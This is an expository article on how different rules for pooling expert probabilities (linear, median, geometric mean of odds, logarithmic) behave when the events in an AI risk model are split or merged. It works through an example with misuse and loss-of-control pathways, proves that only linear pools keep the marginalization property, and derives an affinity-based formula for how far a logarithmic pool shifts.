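# How pooled expert probabilities change when the events in a risk model are split or merged

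## Risk models, levels of detail and ways of pooling experts

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for an event into one probability. Risk analysts use it when they ask a panel of experts how likely some harm is and must give a decision-maker a single figure. With most pooling formulas, that figure depends on how finely the analyst has divided up the harm, even when no expert has changed an opinion.

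Suppose two experts each give a 20% probability to AI causing serious harm in the coming year, but disagree about how it would happen. Expert 1 puts 18% on misuse, where people use an AI system to cause harm, and 2% on loss of control, where the system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Expert 2 puts 2% on misuse and 18% on loss of control.

A linear pool, which is an ordinary average, gives 20% for the harm as a whole. Averaging the experts on each pathway gives 10% and 10%, which also adds up to 20%. A logarithmic pool, which uses geometric means, gives 20% for the harm as a whole but about 13% when the analyst pools each pathway separately and adds the results, because the geometric mean of 18% and 2% is only 6%.

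| | Misuse | Loss of control | No serious harm | Any serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 18% | 2% | 80% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 18% | 80% | 20% |
| Linear pool | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool, harm left whole | – | – | 80% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool, harm split by pathway | 6.5% | 6.5% | 87% | 13% |

Both experts said 20%, and neither has learned anything new or made a mistake. Yet if a regulator had set the limit of tolerable risk at 15%, the panel's pooled probability would be above or below that limit depending on the level of detail the analyst chose for the risk model.

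### Risk models and their nodes

A quantitative risk model describes how a harm could come about and attaches numbers to the steps. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modeling as two tasks that belong together. In scenario building, the analyst lays out the causal steps from a hazard, such as a dangerous AI capability, to real damage. In risk estimation, the analyst judges how likely and how severe those steps are.

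The approach comes from older industries, above all nuclear power. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to break a catastrophic failure into smaller events, assign each a probability, and use a logical structure to combine the probabilities into one estimate. Engineers still draw such structures as fault trees, which trace a disaster back to its causes, and event trees, which show what could follow from an initial mishap.

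Each event or quantity that needs an estimate is a node of the model. The organization SaferAI has worked out the method for AI in some detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the frequency with which a sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that follows if it does. For misuse, they split the frequency into the number of people or groups who might try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods. Some nodes in these models hold counts or sums of money, but the puzzle about pathways concerns the nodes that hold probabilities.

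Ideally those probabilities would come from past incidents or realistic tests, but Touzet and colleagues point out that the historical data do not exist and that testing in anything close to real-world conditions is intractable. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems, measure what a system can do but not how often somebody will get hurt. So analysts ask experts. In the cyber study, nine security specialists estimated the nodes of one risk model, discussed their differences with a facilitator, and then estimated again. This process takes up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, and Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models as the experts.

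Either way, the analyst has several numbers for each node and must combine them into one. There is no settled method for this. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, report that the field has no consensus on the state of the art, and they list combining evidence, including expert judgment, in a principled way among its open problems.

How many nodes a model should have is also a matter of judgment. Murray and colleagues give several main reasons for splitting nodes. An expert estimating whether a whole attack would succeed must weigh many considerations at once, whereas a narrower question is easier to answer and to match to a particular benchmark. A finer model also shows where the bottleneck lies, and so where a defense would do most good. They acknowledge drawbacks too. An explicit list of pathways will omit some that an expert's overall hunch might have covered.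 Experts who answer narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, so that their combined answers describe one that could not happen. The team's working rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, and to leave a node whole when good data exist on its outcome but not on its inner workings.

In practice, people find the right level of detail by trial and error. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes three versions of an expert survey. In the first, participants answered questions about every variable in the breakdown of the risk and found it hard to reason at that level of detail. In the second, they gave one judgment on each scenario as a whole, which overloaded them and hid what was driving the rankings. The final version used a level of detail between these two.

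The researchers changed the questions because respondents were struggling, which has no bearing on how likely the harm is. If such changes altered the pooled probability, the result would be hard to explain to anyone relying on it. It would also be harder to compare results between teams. Jackson and colleagues note that comparing outputs is already a challenge when several groups model the same scenario with different structures. Some of the difference between two such models' outputs could be due to arithmetic rather than disagreement about the world.

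### Partitions, coarse and fine

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) follows the standard treatment, in which an event is a set of possible worlds. For example, "serious harm" is the set of all the ways the year could go in which AI causes a serious harm. A partition is a list of events, called cells, of which exactly one will happen.

The coarsest useful partition for the two experts has two cells, serious harm and no serious harm. Splitting serious harm by pathway is a refinement, and it gives three cells: misuse, loss of control, and no serious harm. Merging the two pathways back into serious harm is a coarsening. Refinement has no natural stopping point. Misuse divides into cyberattacks and biological attacks, among others, and each divides by perpetrator, target and method. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack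 for their cyber models alone, before they pruned the list.

Real catastrophes may not fit such a list neatly. A criminal gang might strip the safeguards from an AI system to commit fraud, and the altered system might then escape the gang's control and do something far worse. Defining each pathway by its first cause keeps the cells from overlapping. A harm counts as misuse if the chain of events begins with a person who sets out to do harm with the system, whatever happens later, and as loss of control if the chain begins with the system acting against its operators' wishes. If several serious harms occur in the year, the earliest one determines the cell. The example also assumes that these two beginnings cover every case, but a real model would need another cell for everything else.

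Sometimes pathways are mutually exclusive because of the circumstances, not because of how they are defined. SaferAI's models represent this with a "CHOICE" gate. In one example, an intruder can smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but cannot switch after picking one because of the risk of exposure. If an attacker can try both routes, the pathways overlap and their probabilities can't just be added.

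We also assume for now that every expert is consistent, meaning that their probabilities for the cells of any partition sum to one and their probability for a merged cell equals the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Both experts in the example are consistent, since 18% and 2% make 20%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) make the same assumption through most of *Opinion Pooling*, their survey of the subject, and call it an idealization. People's answers to a broad question often don't match their answers to its parts. If every expert is consistent, any shift in the pooled number comes from the pooling rule alone.

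### Four pooling rules

Each of n experts gives a probability for an event A. The first expert's probability is p₁(A), the second's is p₂(A), and so on. Each expert also has a weight, w₁ to wₙ. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. An analyst with no reason to trust one expert over another gives each a weight of 1/n.

The **linear pool** is the weighted average:

P(A) = w₁ × p₁(A) + … + wₙ × pₙ(A)

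SaferAI's models use an equal-weight linear pool. The team picks an expert at random, runs the whole model on that expert's numbers, and repeats this many times, so that the collected results are a mixture of the experts' views. The cyber risk model in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) also uses a linear pool, for specialists' estimates of how well security controls work, because a mixture preserves their disagreement. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out that averaging is exactly right when only one of several alternative cases holds, each number is the probability of the event in one of those cases, and the weights are the probabilities of the cases. Under mild conditions, linear pools are also the only pooling rules whose results never change when events are split or merged.

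The **median** is the middle number when the analyst puts the experts' probabilities in order. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and practiced forecasters about AI, reports medians in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Part of the median's appeal is that a wild guess at either end does not move it. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add the democratic argument that, with an odd number of experts, the median is the one value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. With an even number there are two middle values, and the analyst needs a convention, such as taking the lower one, drawing lots or, most commonly, taking the midpoint. For two experts the midpoint is the average, so this version of the median gives the same result as a linear pool in the running example.

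The **geometric mean of odds** starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25, or one to four. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds together, each raised to the power of that expert's weight, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds of A = (odds₁)^w₁ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ

P(A) = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The method is popular in forecasting. Tammet and colleagues note that averaging log odds and then pushing the result further from even odds has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines the forecasts of language models using a version with coefficients fitted to past forecasts. The rule responds strongly to confident opinions. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the pooled figure is about 3%, where a plain average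 would be 25%. The rule applies to one yes-or-no event at a time, so the result doesn't depend on how the experts divide up the remaining possibilities.

The **logarithmic pool** extends the same idea to a partition with any number of cells, C₁ to Cₘ. For each cell the analyst takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, G, and then divides by the total over all the cells:

G(C) = p₁(C)^w₁ × … × pₙ(C)^wₙ

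P(C) = G(C) / [G(C₁) + … + G(Cₘ)]

The pooled probability of a larger event is the sum of the pooled probabilities of the cells inside it. On a partition with two cells, the result is the same as pooling by the geometric mean of odds.

The division is needed because the geometric means may not sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who give probabilities of 20%, 60% and 70% to the eradication of polio by 2030. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.438, and the geometric mean of their probabilities for the opposite outcome is 0.458. Dividing each mean by their sum, 0.896, gives eradication a pooled probability of 49%.

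Bayesian statisticians use logarithmic pools to merge experts' prior distributions, and software such as *bayprior* (2026) offers both logarithmic and linear pools. In machine learning, a logarithmic pool is often called a "product of experts", as *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes. Its main theoretical attraction is that an analyst can update every expert's distribution on a shared finding and then pool, or pool first and then update, and get the same answer. A linear pool guarantees this only if one expert has all the weight.

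The scaling step also makes the result depend on the partition. The total in the denominator runs over the cells that the analyst listed, and a different list can give a different total. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, therefore define the pool only over a specified partition. Elkin and Pettigrew show the effect with two people who both give 50% to no rain. One gives one-sixth to heavy rain and one-third to light rain, and the other does the reverse. The pooled probability of no rain is 50% when the cells are rain and no rain, but 51.5% (which they print as 0.52) when rain is split into heavy and light. The AI example has the same structure, but the disagreement within the split cell is much sharper, so the pooled probability moves by seven percentage points instead of one and a half. A logarithmic pool published without its list of cells is incomplete, because the experts'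 probabilities alone do not determine the result.

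## The marginalization property and why it leads to weighted averages

A pooling rule has the marginalization property if pooling the experts' probabilities for each fine cell and then adding up the results gives the same probability as adding up each expert's probabilities first and then pooling. The logarithmic pool lacks this property. The name comes from tables of figures, where the row and column totals go in the margin.

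To put it exactly, take any partition and a coarser one that merges some of its cells. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the experts' probabilities on the fine cells, and let p₁′, …, pₙ′ be what each expert gets on the coarse cells by adding. F stands for the pooling rule. The rule has the marginalization property if, whatever the experts' opinions, every event A made up of coarse cells satisfies

F(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) = F(p₁′, …, pₙ′)(A)

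In the example of the two AI experts, where A is serious harm, the two sides of the marginalization equation are 13% and 20% under a logarithmic pool. Under a linear pool they are always equal, because a weighted average is a sum and its terms can be added in any order.

### Event-wise independence

The property has an equivalent form that is easier to work with, though it has no obvious connection with merging. Event-wise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Each event A then has its own function f_A, and

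P(A) = f_A(p₁(A), …, pₙ(A))

The statistician Kevin McConway, who proved the equivalence in 1981, called this the weak setwise function property. It is weak because the function may differ from one event to another. The strong version requires the same function for every event.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapt McConway's argument to a single fixed family of events. If a rule is event-wise independent, merging cells leaves every expert's probability for A unchanged, so f_A gives the same output and the rule has the marginalization property. Conversely, suppose a rule has the marginalization property. For any event A, merging everything inside A into one cell and everything outside it into another gives a two-cell partition, on which the probability of A determines an expert's whole opinion. The pooled probability of A on this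 partition can therefore depend only on the experts' probabilities for A. By the marginalization property, the pooled probability of A is the same on any finer partition, so the rule is event-wise independent.

This equivalence holds only if the pooled result must be a probability function, in which the probability of a whole equals the sum of the probabilities of its parts. An analyst could instead apply the geometric mean of odds to each event separately, using only the experts' probabilities for that event. In the AI example, this gives 6.3% for each pathway and 20% for serious harm. These results don't form a probability function, because the pathway probabilities don't add up to 20%.

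Event-wise independence has the practical advantage of preventing a kind of manipulation. Dietrich and List give the example of someone who controls the list of events and wants to influence the pooled probability of snow. If the rule is event-wise independent, adding hail to the list won't help. Critics of the property include the statistician Dennis Lindley.

### Consistent output and changes of scale

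A logarithmic pool can lack the marginalization property and still be consistent on any one partition. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, define linear and logarithmic pools on a fixed list of the finest possible states, where each produces a proper probability distribution. An auditor would therefore find no arithmetic error in a single risk model, and would see the inconsistency only by comparing two models or two versions of one model.

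The logarithmic pool comes close to event-wise independence. The ratio between the pooled probabilities of two cells depends only on the experts' probabilities for those two cells, which Pennock and Wellman call proportional dependence on states. The other cells affect the pooled probabilities only through the scaling step.

People also confuse the marginalization property with invariance under relabelling. Renaming the cells or listing them in another order affects neither kind of pool. Neither does a change of scale, though this is less obvious. When the outcome is a quantity such as the cost of an incident, each expert gives a density, a curve in which the area over a range is the probability of that range. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) surveys rules for pooling such curves. A logarithmic pool of densities works point by point instead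 of cell by cell, and the scaling step makes the total area one.

It would be reasonable to worry that the answer depends on whether the analyst measures cost in dollars or on a logarithmic scale. It doesn't. If y = h(x) is a smooth, increasing change of scale, each expert's density for x equals that expert's density for y multiplied by the slope h′(x). The weighted geometric mean raises this slope to the power of each expert's weight, and the weights sum to one:

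h′(x)^w₁ × … × h′(x)^wₙ = h′(x)

The pooled density therefore picks up the same factor as each expert's density, and the two scales give matching results.

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result when the scale of measurement changes, because all the outcomes stay distinct, but it can give a different result when outcomes are merged. Suppose two experts describe the cost of an AI incident with bell curves on a scale of powers of ten. One curve is centered on $1 million and the other on $100 million, and both have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Pooling them logarithmically with equal weights gives a bell curve of the same width centered on $10 million, which puts a 2.3% probability on a cost above $1 billion. If the analyst instead reduces each curve to whether the cost exceeds $1 billion before pooling, the experts' probabilities are 0.13% and 15.9%, and the pooled probability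 is 1.6%.

### Why only weighted averages have the property

A pooling rule has zero preservation if it gives probability zero to any event that every expert gives probability zero. McConway's main theorem says that, when there are at least three cells, a rule that accepts any consistent opinions the experts might hold has both this property and the marginalization property only if it is a linear pool. The pool's weights are nonnegative, sum to one, and are the same for every event.

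János Aczél and Carl Wagner had published a closely related result in 1980. They started from the fact that geometric means, harmonic means and root-mean-squares have to be rescaled to make the pooled probabilities sum to one. They proved that weighted arithmetic means are the only averages that don't need this rescaling. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a proof that uses little more than school algebra.

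Let A, B and C be three disjoint cells. Let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for A, and y the list for B. In the AI example, x is (18%, 2%) and y is (2%, 18%). We add lists expert by expert, so x + y is (20%, 20%). Event-wise independence gives a function for each cell, which we call f_A, f_B and f_C.

Suppose the experts give x to A, y to B, everything that remains to C, and nothing to any other cell. By zero preservation the other cells get a pooled probability of zero. The pooled probabilities must sum to one, so

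f_A(x) + f_B(y) + f_C(1 − x − y) = 1

Now suppose the experts move all their probability for A over to B. They give nothing to A, x + y to B, and the same as before to C. Zero preservation removes A from the sum, which leaves

f_B(x + y) + f_C(1 − x − y) = 1

The experts' opinions about C are identical in the two cases, so its pooled probability is identical too. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

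f_B(x + y) = f_A(x) + f_B(y)

If y is zero, f_B(y) is zero as well, and the equation becomes f_B(x) = f_A(x). Since A and B could have been any two cells, all the cells share a single function f, and

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

The equation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) is called Cauchy's functional equation. A geometric mean does not satisfy it. In the AI example, f(x) and f(y) would each be 6%, which add up to 12%, but f(x + y) would be 20%.

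The next step separates the experts. Let g₁(x₁) be the value of f when expert 1 gives probability x₁ and all the others give zero, and define g₂ to gₙ in the same way. Because f is additive,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

and each g is additive too. Call g₁(1) the weight w₁. The number 1 consists of m pieces of size 1/m, so g₁(1/m) must be w₁/m. Putting k of these pieces together gives g₁(k/m) = w₁ × k/m. So g₁ simply multiplies by w₁, at least when the expert's probability is a fraction.

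Irrational numbers need one more argument, because Cauchy's equation also has irregular solutions that match a straight line at every fraction but differ from it at some irrational numbers. These solutions are unbounded, so they cannot give pooled probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Since g₁ is never negative, g₁(x + y) = g₁(x) + g₁(y) is at least g₁(x), so g₁ never decreases. Any irrational x lies between two fractions that can be chosen as close to it as we like. The value g₁(x) lies between w₁ times the lower fraction and w₁ times the upper one, so it must equal w₁ × x.

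Adding the experts' separate contributions gives f(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The weights can't be negative, because each is a pooled probability. If every expert is certain of A, the pooled probability is zero for every other cell and therefore one for A. The formula gives A a pooled probability of w₁ + … + wₙ, so the weights sum to one. The pooled probability of a larger event is the sum of its cells' pooled probabilities, so the same weights apply to it.

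The strong version of event-wise independence, which uses one function for every event, implies zero preservation. The impossible event has probability zero for every expert and in the pooled result, so the common function must turn a list of zeros into zero for every event. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, credit McConway and a 1982 paper by Wagner with the finding that, with three or more cells, the pooling rules that satisfy this strong version are exactly the linear pools.

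### What "only linear pooling" covers

The theorem needs three cells. With two, the only thing left to merge is the whole partition, and the marginalization property asks for almost nothing. An analyst could square the average probability of A and give the remainder to not-A, and the result would pass. If the analyst also wants to treat an event and its opposite alike, the pooling function has to satisfy

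f(1 − x) = 1 − f(x)

The geometric mean of odds and many other symmetric rules do this. A forecasting tournament of unrelated yes-or-no questions would therefore never show a difference between these rules and a linear pool in this respect.

Dropping zero preservation lets in a further ingredient. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that a rule with the marginalization property must have the form

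P(A) = w₁ × p₁(A) + … + wₙ × pₙ(A) + (1 − w₁ − … − wₙ) × Q(A)

where Q is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the experts' answers. It might come from records of past incidents, or, as Koliander and colleagues suggest, from the opinion of whoever is doing the pooling. Harms that every expert rules out can then get a positive probability.

Q has to be consistent across levels of detail, so the analyst can't set it by treating whichever cells are listed as equally likely. Suppose the analyst puts 80% of the weight on the two AI experts and 20% on such a distribution. With two cells, that distribution gives serious harm a probability of 50%, and the pooled figure is 26%. If serious harm is then split into two cells, making three in all, its probability under that distribution rises to two-thirds, and the pooled figure rises to 29%. Although the formula looks like Genest's, it uses a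 different Q for each list of cells.

Genest allows weights between −1 and 1, provided no group of them adds up to more than 1 or less than −1. Negative weights can occur when there are few cells. Wagner gives an example in which one expert has a weight of −1/(m − 1), where m is the number of cells, the others have a weight of zero, and Q is uniform. With three cells, each pooled probability is half of one minus the expert's probability, so Expert 1's figures of 18%, 2% and 80% become 41%, 49% and 10%. These sum to 100%, and merging the two pathways gives 90% whether it is done before or after pooling. The rule is absurd, because the pooled probability of an event falls when the only expert it uses raises theirs, but it has the marginalization property.

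Rules with negative weights become harder to construct as the number of cells grows. A cell's pooled probability is lowest when the experts with negative weights are certain of that cell and the others rule it out. It stays at or above zero only if Q's contribution offsets the negative weights, and this must hold in every cell even though Q's total probability is limited. If there are m cells and the positive weights sum to M, the negative weights can total at most (1 − M)/(m − 1) in size, which is no more than 1/2 for three cells and 1/999 for a thousand. With infinitely many cells the maximum is zero, which agrees with a theorem that Aczél, Ng and Wagner published in 1984. Koliander and colleagues exclude negative weights for densities because some sets of opinions would produce negative values. Since an analyst can always split the cells of a risk model further, a rule meant to work at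 any level of detail can't use negative weights.

The weights must also be the same for every event. This is a drawback, because it seems natural to give a security specialist more weight on misuse and an alignment researcher more weight on loss of control. Suppose the analyst gives Expert 1 a weight of 0.9 on misuse and Expert 2 a weight of 0.9 on loss of control. Each pathway then gets 16.4%, for a total of 32.8%, although both experts put serious harm at 20%. With the 80% for no serious harm, the three cells add up to 112.8%. Rescaling them to total 100% would restore consistency, but the pooled probability of misuse would then depend on what the experts think about the other cells. Dietrich and List acknowledge that weights by area of expertise are appealing and that linear pooling does not allow them.

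Weights that depend on the reported probabilities cause a similar problem, even if every set of weights sums to one. An analyst might average the experts equally but leave out anyone who gives a listed cell less than 1%, taking such confidence as a sign of carelessness. One expert gives 29.5% to misuse and 0.5% to loss of control, and another gives 5% to each.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Any serious harm |
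|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 29.5% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Second expert | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Pooled, harm left whole | – | – | 20% |
| Pooled, harm split by pathway | 5% | 5% | 10% |

If the analyst asks only about serious harm, the rule includes both experts and the pooled probability is 20%. If the analyst asks about the pathways, the rule excludes the first expert and the pooled probability is 10%. Both results are weighted averages, but the rule doesn't have the marginalization property. Weights based on the experts' record on earlier questions avoid this inconsistency, as long as the analyst fixes them before seeing the new answers.

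*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes an analyst who, with some justification, adds an eccentric question to a survey to find out whose other answers to ignore. The paper argues that fixed weights waste this information.

Linear pools include dictatorship, in which one expert has a weight of one and all the others have zero. The theorem allows this, and some additional requirements rule out every other linear pool. According to another result of Genest's, cited by Pennock and Wellman, one such requirement is that the order of pooling and updating on evidence should not matter.

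Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose the experts' figures and the pooled figures must all be whole percentages. The additive argument still applies, so each expert's weight is 100 times the pooled probability when that expert gives 1% and the others give zero. That pooled probability is a whole number of percentage points, so the weight is a whole number. Since the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, one expert has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Wagner reports this as a general theorem, proved with Mark Shattuck, for probabilities restricted to a finite set of values. Allowing the pooled figures more decimal places than the experts' answers avoids the problem. Even with a linear pool, though, rounding each pathway before adding them up can still cause small shifts.

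### Lists of events with gaps

So far the pooled result has covered every event that can be built from the cells. A real panel may give probabilities for a blizzard and for a rise in interest rates without considering the event "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". Dietrich and List study pooling on lists that must include the opposite of each event but need not include combinations of events. They think event-wise independence is easier to defend on such a list, because it seems odd to pool opinions about an artificial combination while ignoring opinions about its parts.

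Non-linear rules can most easily give consistent probabilities when the events are nested, like a series of thresholds. Suppose the list contains only "damage above $1 million", "damage above $1 billion" and their opposites. One rule that Dietrich and List describe squares the linear pool for each threshold event. If two experts give 30% and 50% to the lower threshold and 10% each to the higher one, the pooled probabilities are 16% and 1%. These are consistent because the larger loss is less likely than the smaller one. Any rule that never lowers its output when the experts raise their probabilities will never make a higher threshold more likely than a lower one. The geometric mean of odds is one such rule.

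The squared rule was consistent only because the list of events left out the range between the thresholds. The pooled figures imply a 15% probability of damage between $1 million and $1 billion. But the experts give that range probabilities of 20% and 40%, and squaring their average gives 9%.

When the events are not nested, which pooling rules are acceptable depends on how much of the experts' agreement the rule must preserve. For example, the theft of a model, an attack on a power grid and the failure of a safety audit have no logical connection, so any three probabilities for them are consistent with one another. If the analyst requires only that the pool be certain about a listed event whenever all the experts are, the geometric mean of odds is acceptable.

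Dietrich and List also consider a stricter requirement, consensus compatibility, which covers events that are not on the list. If every expert's probabilities are consistent with some event being certain, the pooled probabilities must be consistent with it too. Suppose one expert gives three events 90%, 5% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. Each expert's probabilities sum to 100%, so each expert could be certain that at least one of the events will happen. The geometric mean of odds gives 41%, 41% and 5%. These sum to less than 87%, so they are not consistent with that certainty. A linear pool gives 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%, which still sum to 100%.

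Under this stricter requirement, Dietrich and List prove that event-wise independence leads to linear pooling on every list that is not nested and has more than four events, not counting the impossible and certain events. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) adapts the theorem to probabilities for logical formulas. Weaker requirements allow non-linear rules on more lists, and pooling must then be linear only when the events have closer logical ties. Three claims from a climate panel have such a tie: carbon dioxide is above a threshold, this level would make Arctic summers ice-free, and Arctic summers are not ice-free. Any two can be true together, but not all three. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) require event-wise independence only for basic events and derive the rest from those.

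This freedom disappears when the pathways are mutually exclusive. Wagner's proof uses only the separate cells, the requirement that their pooled probabilities sum to one, and zero preservation, and doesn't require pooling any merged event. So if an analyst lists three or more exclusive pathways that cover every case, and wants each one's pooled probability to depend only on the experts' opinions about that pathway, the analyst must use a linear pool, even if nobody asks about a combination of pathways.

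## How far, and in which direction, a logarithmic pool moves

In the example of the two AI experts, splitting serious harm into misuse and loss of control lowers its logarithmically pooled probability from 20% to 13%. The drop is larger when the experts disagree more about what a serious harm would look like if one happened. Disagreement about what a year without serious harm would look like raises the pooled probability of serious harm. One short formula describes both effects.

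### The shift formula

Let E be the event of interest, such as serious harm, and let C be a cell inside it. An expert's probability for C is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of C given E:

p₁(C) = p₁(E) × p₁(C | E)

Expert 1 gives 20% to serious harm and 18% to misuse, so Expert 1 thinks a serious harm would have a 90% chance of being misuse. Expert 2 thinks the chance is 10%.

A logarithmic pool starts from G(C), the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each cell. The geometric mean of a set of products is the product of the geometric means, so

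G(C) = G(E) × [p₁(C | E)^w₁ × … × pₙ(C | E)^wₙ]

G(E) is the same for every cell inside E. Adding up the cells therefore gives G(E) × a(E), where a(E) is the sum of the terms in square brackets:

a(E) = sum over the cells C inside E of p₁(C | E)^w₁ × … × pₙ(C | E)^wₙ

This sum is the affinity of the experts' opinions within E. The same steps give G(N) × a(N) for the opposite event N, which here is no serious harm. The pool's scaling step divides both totals by the same number and leaves their ratio alone, so the pooled odds of E are G(E) × a(E) divided by G(N) × a(N). If the analyst leaves both events whole, the pooled odds are just G(E) divided by G(N). Hence

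odds after splitting = odds before splitting × a(E) / a(N)

An event that the analyst leaves whole has an affinity of 1, because its only cell has probability one given the event.

Neither affinity depends on the experts' probabilities for E as a whole. Suppose Expert 1 gave serious harm 40% and Expert 2 gave it 10%, but each still divided it 90 to 10 in favor of a different pathway. Splitting E would again multiply the pooled odds by 0.6, lowering the probability from 21.4% to 14.0%.

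For two experts with equal weights, the affinity is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of how much two distributions overlap. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. Van Enk (2023), in *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition*, notes that a geometric pool of two distributions has to be divided by this coefficient to make it sum to 1. The statistician Kameo Matusita extended the coefficient to any number of distributions in 1967, and *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012) gives the version with unequal weights. The shift formula applies this measure separately inside the harm and outside it.

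### Why splitting an event can't raise its probability

An affinity is never more than 1. By Hölder's inequality, the sum of weighted geometric means is at most the weighted geometric mean of the sums. Each expert's probabilities for the cells given E sum to 1, so the weighted geometric mean of those sums is also 1.

For this case the proof takes two lines. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so for each cell

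p₁(C | E)^w₁ × … × pₙ(C | E)^wₙ ≤ w₁ × p₁(C | E) + … + wₙ × pₙ(C | E)

Summing this inequality over the cells gives a(E) ≤ w₁ + … + wₙ = 1. The two means are equal only when the numbers being averaged are equal, so the affinity is 1 only if all the experts with positive weight divide E among its cells in the same proportions.

Splitting only the harm lowers its pooled probability, and splitting only the no-harm outcome raises it, unless the experts agree on the proportions of the split, in which case the probability stays the same. If the analyst splits both outcomes, the pooled probability of harm falls when the experts agree less about the proportions within the harm than about those within the no-harm outcome, and rises when they agree more.

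Risk models tend to divide harm more finely than the absence of harm. An analyst may list dozens of ways for things to go wrong and put everything else into one cell called "no serious harm". A logarithmic pool over such a list gives harm a probability no higher than it would if the analyst had treated harm as a single event.

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It helps to explain why disagreement about details lowers an event's pooled probability. Balsubramani (2026) states in *Information from coincidences* that, of all distributions, the logarithmic pool has the smallest weighted average relative entropy from the experts' distributions, and that this minimum is minus the natural logarithm of those distributions' affinity.

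Within serious harm, the closest compromise between a 90–10 division and a 10–90 division is 50–50, whose relative entropy from each expert's division is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. When the pool is computed over the separate pathways, each unit of probability on serious harm therefore adds 0.51 to its average relative entropy from the experts, while probability on an undivided no-harm cell adds nothing extra. The best overall compromise assigns less probability to harm as a result, and its log odds of harm are lower by the same 0.51 than if the pathways were merged. In effect, disagreement about how a harm would happen counts as a reason to think that it won't, which a Bayesian may or may not accept.

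### The two AI experts in full

The harm affinity in the running example is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Each expert's odds of serious harm are 0.25, and so are the pooled odds before splitting. After splitting, the pooled odds are 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, a probability of 0.15/1.15, or 13.0%.

Suppose instead that the analyst keeps serious harm as a single event and splits the no-harm outcome by whether AI capabilities advance quickly or slowly during the year. Expert 1 gives 72% to a harmless year of fast progress and 8% to a harmless year of slow progress. Expert 2 gives 8% and 72%. The no-harm affinity is also 0.6, so the odds of harm rise to 0.25/0.6 = 0.417, a probability of 29.4%.

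| What the analyst splits | Harm affinity | No-harm affinity | Pooled odds of harm | Pooled probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Harm only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.15 | 13.0% |
| No harm only | 1 | 0.6 | 0.417 | 29.4% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 20% |

When both outcomes are split, the pooled probability of harm returns to 20%. The geometric means are 6% for each of the two harmful cells and 24% for each of the two harmless ones, so harm receives 12 out of 60, or 20%. The two shifts cancel because the experts disagree equally sharply on both sides. If they instead agreed on how likely fast progress was in a harmless year, the no-harm affinity would be 1 and the probability of harm would stay at 13.0%, even with two cells on each side.

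Splitting the no-harm outcome doesn't affect how the pool divides the probability of harm between misuse and loss of control, because the ratio between two cells' pooled probabilities doesn't depend on the other cells. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, regards this independence as an essential property of logarithmic pooling. Pooling the experts' probabilities for each pathway, given that harm occurs, therefore gives the same result as pooling their full distributions and then conditioning on harm.

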